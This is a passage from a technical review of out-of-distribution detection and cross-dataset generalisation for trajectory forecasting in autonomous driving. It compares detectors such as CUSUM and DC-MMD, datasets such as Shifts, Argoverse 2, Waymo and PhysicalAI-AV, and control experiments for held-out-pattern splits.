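| Mode-aware CUSUM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| DC-MMD | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

On all three datasets, the mode-aware CUSUM scores below the 0.93 it scored with the same forecaster a year earlier. The altered cases have probably changed, so an AUROC from one of these papers depends on the test cases as well as the method. In 2026 all the methods receive only the sequence of errors. The latent mixture was designed to use internal features as well, so its low scores are weak evidence of how its original form would perform.

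DC-MMD collects 50 errors, pairs each with the one before it, and measures how much the distribution of these pairs differs from that of ordinary driving. It then accumulates the differences as CUSUM does. Pairing helps because a shift can change the order of easy and hard moments without changing how common they are. When DC-MMD detects 95% of OOD cases, it also flags 24% of ordinary cases on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape.

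### Delays that do not add up

Guo and Su compared the delays of the plain and mode-aware forms in simulated sequences, under four assumptions about how driving switches between the low-error and high-error groups. In the first version of the 2025 paper, the reductions in the text don't match the table.

| Switching between groups | Delay, plain | Delay, mode-aware | Reduction from these figures | Reduction in the text |
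|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the current group | 12.5 | 8.2 | 34% | 87% |
| Random at every step | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% | 80% |
| Never | 15.3 | 9.5 | 38% | 10% |
| Arbitrary | 13.8 | 8.9 | 36% | 77% |

The mode-aware form is faster according to both the text and the table, but they differ on where it helps most. The false-alarm rates are a bigger concern. The paper defines this rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so the mode-aware form's rates of 0.12 to 0.15 would mean a false alarm every seven or eight steps, about as long as the detector takes to detect a real change. The column may instead give the share of runs with a false alarm, which would be much less serious.

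In the 2026 results, DC-MMD has a worst-case average delay of 17.5 steps, against 26.9 for the mode-aware CUSUM. But DC-MMD's algorithm as printed looks for a change only at the end of each block of 50 errors, so it would not detect a change early in a block until nearly 50 steps later. A note on computation mentions a sliding window, which could explain the shorter delay if the experiments used one.

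Guo and Su compare these delays at a mean time to false alarm of "≈2". If that meant two steps, a false alarm would nearly always come before detection, and the comparison would be meaningless. The workshop version plots the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, so the 2 may mean 10², or 100 steps. At two forecasts a second, that would still be a false alarm every 50 seconds on average.

### A detector suited to its test cases

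Guo and colleagues choose alterations that raise prediction error, and their detector looks for such a rise. The experiments therefore measure how quickly the detector reacts to worse forecasts, but don't show that unfamiliar behaviour in general makes forecasts worse. These detectors miss unfamiliar motion that is easy to predict, as slightly faster driving can be.

The detector also needs the true future before it can score a forecast. On nuScenes each forecast covers 12 positions, or six seconds, so its full ADE is known only six seconds later. A delay of three steps adds 1.5 seconds. By then a car at 10 m/s has travelled 75 metres since the first bad forecast. The reported delays don't include the six-second wait. Scoring only the first second of each forecast would shorten the wait, but early errors are smaller and provide less evidence.

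Full-knowledge CUSUM also needs to know how errors are distributed after the change. Guo and colleagues fitted that distribution to the altered cases themselves, so the detector had information that an engineer would not have on the road. The mode-aware CUSUM takes the post-change distribution as an input too.

The 2024 paper includes a version that needs less information. It assumes that the change moves the whole distribution of errors upwards by some amount κ. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the true shift is η, the average evidence per step after the change is

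κ(η − κ/2)/σ².

The formula gives a positive value only if the assumed shift κ is less than twice the true shift. Guo and colleagues tried a true shift of 2.5. The detector worked with κ = 1 but failed with κ = 5, where the formula gives zero, and with κ = 10, where it gives a negative number. It is therefore safer to underestimate the shift than to overestimate it. DC-MMD makes no assumption about the size or direction of the shift. In the 2026 test with an unknown change, its delay was 16.7 steps, compared with 16.4 for the version with a well-chosen κ.

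### A pedestrian who runs at the car

In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager altered held-out recordings of real pedestrians so that the pedestrian runs head-on at an approaching car. They scripted this behaviour from a description of a danger, rather than searching for an alteration that exploits the weaknesses of a particular forecasting model.

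Their OOD score is the disagreement within an ensemble of small networks, measured as the variance of the predicted positions in the direction where they spread most. It can be computed without knowing the true future, so it can warn before a collision. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks the scores of normal cases kept out of training. With 100 such cases and a permitted false-alarm rate of 4%, the threshold is the 97th smallest score. In their experiment, the actual false-alarm rate was 4.4% for a 4% target.

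This guarantee covers a single prediction, but a car makes many during one crossing. If 20 predictions were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. Neighbouring predictions are similar, so the real figure should be lower. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many dangerous pedestrians the detector misses, which only a test can measure. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager report that the detector reliably recognised the altered behaviour, but they made their test cases from only a handful of original recordings, so the evidence is limited.

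After an alarm, the car stops relying on the forecast and keeps clear of everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. A false alarm therefore delays the car but doesn't make it less safe. The car avoided every collision in the tests, and in normal conditions it made better progress than a cautious method that always plans around reachable areas. A check on the pedestrian's speed would be a useful baseline, because running may be enough to detect these cases.

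### Onset during a drive and lost realism

Measuring detection delay requires a drive that begins normally and changes at a known moment. Altering a drive can produce this, whereas removing a pattern produces test cases that are unfamiliar from the start. But the sequences used so far may not be continuous drives. A nuScenes scene has only about 40 annotated moments, too few to fill one of DC-MMD's 50-error blocks, so Guo and Su presumably joined errors from several scenes.

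Drivers actually made the held-out turns and drove at the held-out high speeds, and other road users responded to them. Guo and Su instead alter recorded trajectories, and present the changes as the visible effects of snow, sensor failures or an emergency vehicle cutting in. But snow would slow all the traffic for minutes, whereas the alteration moves only a few recorded positions. If the rest of the recording is left unchanged, other road users don't react to the alteration, and the altered road user's future still follows from its original past.

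Whether each frame looks ordinary depends on how often the dataset records positions. Moving a single position by half a metre changes the apparent acceleration there by twice the displacement divided by the squared time step. With half a second between positions, the change is 4 m/s², comparable to firm braking. With a tenth of a second, it is 100 m/s², which no car can produce, so a half-metre change would have to be spread over several positions to stay within the 2026 limits. Guo and Su could test the claim that each frame looks ordinary by running a range check on speed and acceleration over the altered cases and reporting its AUROC beside those of the other detectors.

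## Recorded shifts in city, weather and dataset

Malinin and colleagues released the Shifts dataset in 2021 to test models under changes of place and weather. It contains traffic recorded in real snow. A recording counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) based on its place and weather, regardless of how the road users in it behaved.

### Training in dry Moscow

All 388,406 training sequences come from Moscow in dry weather. Of the 36,804 evaluation sequences, 9,939 (27%) are out of distribution because they come from an unseen city, such as Ann Arbor or Tel Aviv, or from rain, sleet or snow. Each sequence has five positions per second, and the model observes five seconds and predicts the next five. It receives the motion of vehicles and pedestrians and a detailed map, with speed limits and traffic-light states, but no camera images. Snow can therefore affect the input only by changing how road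 users move or by causing errors in tracking them.

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, trained a version of HiVT on these data to predict five futures, each with a probability. Their main measure is the weighted ADE, which multiplies each future's ADE by its probability and adds the results. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a future with an ADE of 1 metre and 0.3 to one with an ADE of 4 metres, its weighted ADE is 1.9 metres, while its minADE is 1 metre.

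| Measure | ID | OOD | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ADE | 1.031 m | 1.234 m | 20% |
| minADE, five guesses | 0.394 m | 0.473 m | 20% |
| minFDE, five guesses | 0.748 m | 0.968 m | 29% |

For the four baseline models from the Shifts paper, the weighted ADE rose by 21% to 27% in the other cities and weather conditions. Some of this rise may be due to faster roads or harder junctions in those cities rather than unfamiliarity. The comparison can't separate these effects because it includes no model trained on those cities and weather conditions.

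OOD sequences also probably have about a third fewer agents to predict than in-distribution sequences. The weighted ADE over the whole evaluation set is 1.072 metres, which fits an OOD share of 20%, although 27% of the sequences are OOD. This is probably because the averages count agents rather than sequences. A detector could pick up this difference in traffic without recognising anything about the city or the weather.

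### A Gaussian mixture in the latent space

The latent Gaussian mixture, which Guo and Su later used as a baseline, comes from this work. It works as follows.

1. Train the forecasting model on dry Moscow traffic, then freeze its encoder. For each agent, the encoder turns the agent's motion and everything within 50 metres of it into a vector h of 128 numbers.
2. Fit a mixture of six Gaussian distributions to the vectors from the training data. Each has a weight φ, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the cluster spreads in each direction.
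3. For a test case, calculate the density of the mixture at its vector. The OOD score is −log Σ_c φ_c N(h | μ_c, Σ_c), where the sum runs over the six Gaussians, so a low density gives a high score.

Suppose there is only one feature, with values near 0 for standing cars and near 10 for moving ones, and that a higher score means a less familiar value. A mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives a score of 1.6 at 0 and 13.4 at 5, where there are no training cases. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would be centred at 5, so 5 would be scored as the most familiar value.

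Wiederer and colleagues chose six Gaussians because this number gave the highest AUROC on a separate development set. They needed labelled OOD cases to make this choice, though it concerns only one setting.

The table shows results for scores computed with their HiVT-based model. The last row shows results for the gradient-based detector of De Vita and colleagues, which uses the same trained encoder.

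| OOD score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood under the model's own forecast | 50.3% |
| Error predicted by a separate network | 52.3% |
| Variance of a Gaussian process on the latent features | 52.6% |
| Average confidence in the predicted futures | 54.6% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% |
| Gradient of the past-forecasting loss (2026) | 71.0% |

Other groups' published methods for Shifts, which used other forecasting models, scored between 50.9% and 54.0%. Wiederer and colleagues report a lead of 2.8 percentage points over the best of these. On their own forecasting model, the lead over average confidence is only 2.2 points. When they retrained that model with a fixed spread around every predicted position, the mixture's AUROC rose to 59.3%. Changing how the encoder was trained therefore mattered about as much as the choice among the 2023 detectors.

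### Why detection on Shifts is weak

Several of these scores measure how difficult a forecast is, which is a weak indicator of where a recording was made. Wiederer and colleagues trained the separate network to predict the weighted ADE from the encoder's features. They then discarded cases one at a time, starting with the highest predicted error, counted each as zero error, and measured the area under the curve of average error. The area is 0.536 for a random order, 0.190 for a perfect order and 0.232 for the network's order, which is 88% of the way from random to perfect.

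Although the network was trained only on Moscow data, it also ranks the OOD cases well by error, with an area of 0.272 compared with 0.617 for a random order. But when its predicted error is used as the OOD score, the AUROC is only 52.3%. The Gaussian mixture detects OOD cases slightly better, but its error ranking closes only 28% of the gap between random and perfect. Wiederer and colleagues therefore run the two side by side.

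Even the true error would be a poor OOD score here, because a 20% rise in the average is small compared with the variation between cases. The areas for random and perfect order allow a rough estimate of that variation. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 1.3. A rise of 20% moves the logarithms by 0.18, so the AUROC would be

Φ(0.18 / (1.3 × √2)) ≈ 0.54,

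where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score that knew every error exactly would therefore reach about 54%, much the same as the uncertainty scores in the table.

The labels are another likely cause. They apply to whole recordings, so a car that follows its lane at 40 km/h in Ann Arbor is labelled OOD even if thousands of Moscow cars did the same. Light rain may not change anyone's driving. HiVT describes positions relative to each agent, so the coordinates do not identify the city.

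However, poor labels cannot explain all of the mixture's weakness. An AUROC of 71.0% on the same encoder means, by the ceiling formula given earlier, that at most 58% of OOD cases can be strictly indistinguishable from ID cases, so the mixture evidently failed to detect differences that are present in the data.

It is less clear what the gradient detects. De Vita and colleagues compared three training tasks, and for each they tried the loss and the gradient with respect to different parts of the network.

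| Training task | Loss | Gradient, last layer | Gradient, latent space | Gradient, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the whole past | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Fill in a random half of the past | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Forecast the second half of the past | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

The loss scores 51.0%, so the second half of the past is about as predictable in the OOD recordings as in dry Moscow. The gradient can still differ, because a narrower predicted spread makes it larger. For example, a miss of 1 metre with a spread of 1 metre gives nearly the same loss as a miss of 0.77 metres with a spread of 0.5 metres, but the gradient is about three times as large for the second forecast, even though that forecast is better and more precise.

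Vehicles that move slowly or steadily should get such precise forecasts. If snow or the layout of the other cities makes such vehicles more common, the gradient may partly reflect speed. Testing predicted spread and vehicle speed as OOD scores would show whether it does. De Vita and colleagues report that the result is stable across repeated runs, but only one of the 12 combinations exceeds 61%. If they chose the layer by its score on the evaluation set, the 71% figure is somewhat optimistic.

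Separate results for each city and type of weather would also help. The map features include the speed limit, which American cities set in miles per hour. A limit of 25 mph is 40.2 km/h, an unlikely value for a street in Moscow. If the map stores the exact number, a detector could identify Ann Arbor from it without using any information about the driving. It could not use this shortcut to detect rain in Moscow, so those results should be reported separately.

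### Training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo

Shifts uses one data format throughout. By contrast, in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for which a different company chose the scenes, tracked the road users and drew the maps. They first had to make the forecasting task the same in both datasets.

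| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Common version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed past | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Future | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s in training, first 4.1 s scored |
| Agents to predict | 1 | up to 8 | 1 |
| Lane boundaries | Yes | Not at junctions | Left out |
| Labels for junction lanes | Yes | No | Left out |

A Waymo scene lasts 9.1 seconds, so a five-second past leaves only 4.1 seconds of future. In each Waymo scene, the predicted agent was the first on Waymo's list of prediction targets that was visible throughout and was not the recording car. This left 199,908 Argoverse 2 scenes for training, 24,988 for in-distribution testing and 42,465 Waymo scenes for out-of-distribution testing.

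They compared two established models, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, with their own, Everything Polynomial (EP). QCNet and Forecast-MAE receive and predict sequences of points. EP uses smooth polynomial curves instead, of degree five for an agent's past, three for the lanes and six for the future. Its network predicts the agent's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. Together with the current position, these give seven conditions along each axis, exactly enough to determine the seven coefficients of the future curve.

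The models also differ in how they learn from the agents around the focal agent. QCNet represents the scene from each agent's position, predicts six futures per agent, and weights all agents equally in the loss. Forecast-MAE represents the scene from the focal agent's position and predicts one future for each neighbour. EP-Q treats neighbours as QCNet does, and EP-F as Forecast-MAE does. The table gives the minADE in metres for models trained on Argoverse 2.

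| Model | Parameters | Argoverse 2, one guess | Waymo, one guess | Argoverse 2, six guesses | Waymo, six guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.400 | 0.516 |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.423 | 0.718 |
| EP-F | 0.35 million | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.476 | 0.608 |
| EP-Q | 0.33 million | 1.161 | 1.139 | 0.491 | 0.530 |

EP-Q has the highest errors of the four models on Argoverse 2 and the lowest on Waymo with one predicted trajectory. With six predicted trajectories, QCNet still has slightly lower errors than EP-Q on Waymo.

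The polynomials probably help in two ways. A low-degree curve cannot follow small jumps in the recorded positions, so the network is less likely to learn errors specific to Argoverse 2's tracking. The curves also reduce the difference between the two datasets' maps. Waymo's lane segments are longer, and EP halves them until a cubic curve fits each piece to within 0.1 metres. The polynomials take up 41% as much storage as the original points in Argoverse 2 but only 9% as much in Waymo, which suggests that the two datasets sample their scenes at very different densities. The inputs to QCNet and Forecast-MAE retain that difference.

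Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet to 413,000 parameters and Forecast-MAE to 313,000, but EP was still more robust on Waymo than either of them, so its small size alone does not explain the result.

QCNet's single-guess minFDE also rose less from Argoverse 2 to Waymo when the loss included neighbouring agents, by 1.07 metres instead of 1.80. Forecast-MAE's way of including neighbours made hardly any difference. A model that learns to predict every agent equally should depend less on how a dataset's creators chose the focal agents, which differs between the two datasets.

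Yao and colleagues added mirror images of the scenes to the training data, a common way to enlarge it, and transfer became slightly worse. EP-F's single-guess minADE fell from 1.08 to 1.06 metres on Argoverse 2 but rose from 1.32 to 1.35 metres on Waymo. A mirrored American street has traffic on the left, so the added scenes show driving that neither dataset should contain. The differences are small enough that a repeated run could change them.

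### The reverse direction

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, then trained the same models on 472,235 Waymo scenes and tested them on Argoverse 2. EP-Q's single-guess minADE was 0.643 metres (78%) higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo, although they had expected the larger training set to help. When EP-Q was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, its minADE was 2% lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. They conclude that all the models generalise poorly from Waymo.

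But both percentages compare errors on different test scenes. Almost every model has lower errors when trained and tested on Waymo than when trained and tested on Argoverse 2, so the Waymo scenes may be easier. A better comparison keeps the test scenes fixed and changes the training data, as the next table does with the published minFDE for six guesses, in metres.

| Model | Waymo scenes, trained on Waymo | Waymo scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Waymo |
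|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.696 | 1.016 | 0.701 | 1.212 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.829 | 1.537 | 0.792 | 1.369 |
| EP-F | 0.825 | 1.379 | 0.865 | 1.333 |
| EP-Q | 0.802 | 1.150 | 0.922 | 1.196 |

On the Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raises the error by 43% for EP-Q and 85% for Forecast-MAE. On the Argoverse 2 scenes, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raises it by 30% for EP-Q and 73% for Forecast-MAE. EP-F's error also rises less in the second case. Only QCNet's error rises more, and because of memory limits, Yao and colleagues trained QCNet on Waymo with at most 50 agents and 80 map elements per scene.

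The models trained on Waymo had two advantages in this comparison. They had more than twice as many training scenes, and they learned to predict exactly the 4.1 seconds that are scored, whereas the models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict six seconds. Both advantages make training on Waymo look better throughout the table, so the comparison does not show which dataset is better for training. It does suggest that the difficulty of Argoverse 2 accounts for part of the apparent failure.

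EP-Q also lost accuracy in its best result, the single-guess minADE on Waymo, which had seemed to show no loss. Its error on the same scenes was 0.821 metres when trained on Waymo and 1.139 metres, or 39% higher, when trained on the other dataset. EP-Q still lost the least of the four models in both directions, which supports the case for its built-in assumptions.

### Separating behaviour from equipment and format

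Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the directions, and neither is that people drive differently in the two datasets.

The first is the length of the observed past. Waymo's creators searched their recordings for agents that brake, accelerate or turn after the original 1.1-second past. With a five-second past, much of that behaviour happens before the forecast begins. To check this, Yao and colleagues divided each agent's actual displacement over 4.1 seconds by the distance it would have covered at its starting speed. A car that starts at 10 m/s would cover 41 metres. If it ends up 20.5 metres ahead and 20.5 metres to the left, its value is (0.5, 0.5), compared with (1, 0) for steady straight driving. The values were more widely spread when the forecast began after 1.1 seconds than after five, so the common version, with its five-second past, does make Waymo easier.

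Their other suggested explanation is noise in the recorded positions, which are more accurate in Waymo than in Argoverse 2. Smooth curves help a model that is trained on noisy data and tested on clean data, but they may help less when only the test data is noisy. Adding artificial noise to the Waymo positions would test this directly, since the roads and the behaviour would stay the same.

Testing on a held-out city within one dataset would separate the causes further. Argoverse 2 and Waymo each cover six cities. If a model trained on five of Waymo's cities does well on the sixth but badly on Argoverse 2, format, noise and scene selection are more likely than local driving habits to explain the drop.

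Models that plan from camera images depend even more on the equipment. *BADAS-3.0* compares driving models across datasets, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which are designed for the camera positions on NVIDIA's own cars. On other datasets, each view has to come from the nearest physical camera. According to *BADAS-3.0* (2026), the rear cameras of Argoverse 2 point within 1° of NVIDIA's, while those of nuScenes point about 40° further forward. A larger error on nuScenes could therefore come from the cameras rather than the streets of Boston and Singapore. *BADAS-3.0* also checks the converted paths for errors in rotation, mirroring or scale, which would look just like poor generalisation.

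### Rare scenes in NVIDIA's driving data

NVIDIA built an OOD sample by picking unusual scenes from its PhysicalAI-AV dataset, which it says contains 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) describes the sample as a curated set of rare, ambiguous and safety-critical scenes, such as crowds of pedestrians, work zones, complex intersections and emergencies. Each scene has a marked moment and a written explanation of which road users matter and what the car should do. The description gives no measurement or threshold for what counts as rare, so another group could not apply the same rule to its own recordings.

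Models in the challenge must produce the explanation rather than a path. The hidden test set has 199 clips with 260 marked moments. On 6 October 2026, NVIDIA removed 15 other clips because another of its datasets contained human annotations for them, and those annotations could have revealed the answers. The validation set has 290 clips and is available to researchers who accept the licence.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) also used these clips to test paths planned by Alpamayo-1.5. This model takes camera images and the car's past motion, writes an explanation and then proposes a path for the car. It made six proposals covering 6.4 seconds, and the researchers measured the distance from the best one to the recorded path. They also tested smaller versions of the model, made by removing some of its parameters. The table shows three of the models.

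| Model | minADE, 500 ordinary clips | minADE, 262 OOD clips |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.842 m | 1.000 m |
| 24% removed, protecting explanations and paths | 0.950 m | 1.119 m |
| 30% removed, protecting explanations only | 5.151 m | 3.899 m |

The complete model's error is 19% higher on the OOD clips than on ordinary clips, while the error of the badly damaged model in the last row is lower. The damaged model's error probably falls because cars drive more slowly through crowds and work zones, so even a very poor path ends up fewer metres from the right one. If its error is roughly proportional to the distance driven, cars travel about a quarter less distance in the OOD clips. The complete model's error per metre driven would then be nearly 60% higher on those clips, so the 19% rise may understate how difficult these scenes are.

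The clips are OOD in a weaker sense than the held-out turns and speeds of a constructed split, because they show situations that are rare in the training data rather than absent from it. Of the 153,625 clips in the training part of PhysicalAI-AV, 1,450 appear in the annotations for the OOD sample. Kim and colleagues also tested on 1,271 OOD clips from the training part of the sample, and warn that Alpamayo may already have been trained on them. The 262 validation clips may be new to the model, but it has probably been trained on other clips of work zones and crowds.

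Results from different papers are also hard to combine. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) uses all 290 validation samples and takes the first 4,000 samples of the default split as ordinary driving. Some of the models it compares are released versions trained on different amounts of PhysicalAI-AV data, so a model could get a better OOD result because its training data included more rare scenes. Its own model and three reimplemented methods are easier to compare because all four trained on the same 140,500 samples.

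Kim and colleagues chose their 500 ordinary clips to match the whole test set in country, time of day, season and other recording details. They could instead use the same procedure to match ordinary clips to the OOD clips, and also match the car's speed. Any remaining difference in error would then be stronger evidence that the rare situations themselves are difficult.

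## Whether a removed pattern is new to the model

When a model does worse in another city or on another company's recordings, several things have changed at once, and labels for whole recordings add noise. With a constructed split, the researcher knows that the model has not trained on any case that matches the removal rule, and the sensors, map format and tracking software stay the same. But a removed case may still closely resemble cases that stayed in training, and it may be hard to predict whatever the training data contain.

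### The case for removal

Research on image recognition offers evidence in favour of removal. Researchers commonly train a classifier on one collection of photographs and use a different collection as the OOD cases. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that collections differ in many ways unrelated to the objects in them. To show this, they built a crude detector for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It fits three Gaussians to the pixel values in each colour channel and flags images with unlikely values, so it uses no information about shapes or objects.

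| OOD images | Average precision of the pixel detector |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| One CIFAR-10 class left out of training | 11.2% |

The pixel detector is nearly perfect on four of the five other collections. On a held-out class it is close to chance, which is about 10% because one test image in ten belongs to that class. A simple score based on a trained classifier's confidence reached 34.9%, so some detectors can do better, but they need more than pixel statistics. Ahmed and Courville therefore recommend held-out classes as the standard test. By the same argument, removing turns from Argoverse is a better test than training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo.

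Their results also show that removing a class can leave much of its appearance in the training set. The confidence score detected held-out deer with an average precision of 49.1%, but held-out automobiles with only 14.1%. Trucks stayed in the training set, and the classifier probably classified many automobiles as trucks with high confidence.

### Patterns within reach of the remaining data

The first objection to constructed splits is that the model can sometimes learn the held-out pattern from the remaining data. A right turn is the mirror image of a left turn, and some researchers, including Yao and colleagues, add mirrored scenes to the training data. If a training program flips each scene with probability one half and runs through the data 60 times, the model trains on each left turn as a right turn about 30 times. A network with built-in mirror symmetry gets the same benefit without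 flipping. HiVT rotates each scene, but this doesn't have the same effect because no rotation makes a left bend into a right one. De Vita and colleagues do not say whether they flipped scenes when they trained HiVT without turns.

Flipping would not restore the pattern completely. A mirrored American left turn is a wide right turn in a scene where traffic drives on the left, so tight right turns along the kerb would still be missing. Training the model with and without flipping and comparing its errors on real right turns would show how much flipping reduces the pattern's novelty.

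Mirroring is an unusually clear case. In materials science, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, measured how often models can predict a held-out group after training on the rest of the data. They ran more than 700 tests across three databases, each time removing a group of materials, such as every compound that contains magnesium. They trained models on the remaining materials to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, then tested them on the removed group.

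Most of these tests turned out to be easy. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the test set's average. In tests that each left out one element from the Materials Project database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the elements. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so on 68%.

Li and colleagues then checked where the removed materials lay relative to the training data.

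1. They took the vector of features that represents each material, either from inside the trained network or from the descriptors given to the trees.
2. They compressed these vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. They estimated the density of training materials around each removed material.
4. They counted a removed material as covered by the training data if this density was above a fixed threshold.

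| Removed group | Share covered | Prediction quality |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds with five or more elements | 92% | Lower error than on ordinary test materials |
| Compounds with an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | Good |
| Magnesium compounds | 76% | Much worse on the uncovered part |
| Oxygen compounds | 13% | R² near 0 on the uncovered part, above 0.9 on the covered part |
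| Hydrogen compounds | 13% | R² of 0.8 on the covered part |

Tests on the first two groups measure interpolation, even though the researchers removed every member of the tested group from training. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen are exceptions, and the models made large, systematic errors on them.

One reason for the difference also applies to speed. Rows in the middle of the periodic table were easier than those at the edge because the models could learn from the rows on both sides. If vehicles travelling at 8 to 10 m/s were removed, slower and faster ones would remain in training, so the model could interpolate. Removing everything above 10 m/s is a harder test because only slower examples remain, although a vehicle just above 10 m/s is still very close to the training data.

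Novelty also depends on how the model represents its input. Li and colleagues tested a language model that reads a written description of each material. It did well on ordinary test materials but was the worst of the models on most held-out elements. They suggest this is because it treats each element's symbol as a separate word, while the other models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity, which places a missing element near similar ones. Similarly, if a forecasting model divides every path by the vehicle's current speed, steady driving at 15 m/s looks like steady driving at 8 m/s. Most of what a speed split removes would then be familiar to that model, but much of it could be new to a model that receives plain coordinates.

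Researchers could apply the density check to driving by reporting errors separately for right turns that the training data cover and right turns they don't. The check is rough because reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, and a network may give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one. Li and colleagues also found that density and error are only loosely related for individual materials. But the check would still distinguish a split that is 90% covered from one that is 10% covered.

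### Neighbours that still perform the pattern

The second objection is that neighbouring cars may still turn right in the training scenes. This is a serious problem for HiVT, which also learns to predict the motion of those cars. It matters less for the nuScenes speed split, because CoverNet receives fast neighbours only as context.

The tests on materials avoid this problem because Li and colleagues removed every compound that contains the chosen element, however small its share. The equivalent for driving is to remove every scene in which anybody turns right, which can discard most of a dataset. Another way to address the problem, which discards less data, is to train two models on the same scenes, none of which has a right-turning focal agent. One model learns to predict the neighbours' right turns, and the other receives them only as context. If both predict the removed turns equally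 badly, learning to predict the neighbours' turns made little difference. If the first does much better, the ordinary split had left a good part of the pattern in training.

### Cases that are hard for any model

Removed cases usually differ from kept ones in more than the removed pattern. Ahmed and Courville note that photographs of race cars usually show a race track, and that people often hold ringneck snakes in their hands because the snakes are small. A detector could flag the track or the hand instead of the car or the snake. Similarly, right turns happen at junctions and after braking, and errors in metres tend to grow with speed, so a difference in error between right turns and other cases may partly reflect speed.

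Some held-out classes may also be hard even for a model trained on them. When Ahmed and Courville held out cats, the classifier's error rate on the other nine classes was 2.95%, compared with an average of 3.97% over all ten choices of held-out class. When cats are included, they evidently cause a large share of the mistakes, many of them probably confusions with dogs. Low confidence on a cat could therefore arise because cats are hard to classify as well as because they are new to the model.

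A control model can test whether the detector separates a removed pattern, such as right turns, because the pattern was missing from training. The researcher trains the same model with the same settings but leaves right turns in the training data, then refits the detector and runs it on the same test cases. If the detector still separates right turns from other driving, their absence from training cannot be the cause. The invented numbers below illustrate how to read the results. The middle row is a second control, for which the researcher removes the same number of cases at random.

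| Training data | minFDE, kept cases | minFDE, right turns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 m | 1.50 m | 0.74 |
| Same number removed at random | 1.02 m | 1.55 m | 0.74 |
| Right turns removed | 1.02 m | 2.10 m | 0.79 |

The missing pattern explains about 0.55 metres, or half, of the 1.08-metre error gap in the last row. Removing right turns raises the error on them by 0.60 metres, and random removal accounts for 0.05 metres of that increase. The control model already has a gap of 0.50 metres. If a paper reported only the last row, both the 1.08-metre gap and the AUROC of 0.79 would look like effects of novelty.

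For detection, the share that comes from removing right turns from training is much smaller. The AUROC is 0.79 with right turns removed and 0.74 in the control, or 0.29 and 0.24 above chance, so about 83% of the separation remains when the model has trained on right turns. The figure is similar, at 80%, if both groups of scores are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width, whose centres are 1.14 standard deviations apart without right turns in training and 0.91 with them. Most of what the detector picks up is therefore something about right turns other than their novelty, such as braking.

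The difference of 0.05 also has to be larger than the variation between training runs. Suppose the results from repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so 0.05 could be due to chance. With five runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is about 0.013, and 0.05 is strong evidence of an effect.

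A small difference in AUROC does not prove that the pattern was familiar to the model. The displacement rule on the nuScenes speed split does not use the model, so its AUROC is 1 whatever data the model was trained on, even if fast driving is new to the model. The AUROC comparison shows what the detector responds to, and the forecasting errors are better evidence of whether the model needed the removed cases.

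The control's AUROC can also partly reflect a reasonable response to rarity. If right turns are 3% of the full dataset, a detector based on density should give them fairly high scores. To check this, the researcher can increase the weight of right turns in the control's training data until they are as common as another pattern, such as left turns. If the AUROC then falls from 0.74 to 0.60, rarity explained part of the original score. If it stays at 0.74, difficulty or some property of the motion is a more likely explanation.

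Two further controls help to identify that property. The first uses the quantity in the removal rule directly as an OOD score. If a neural detector does no better than this score, the split gives no reason to prefer the neural detector. The second plots the detector's score against speed for the kept cases alone. A steady rise would suggest that the detector measures speed even among familiar vehicles.

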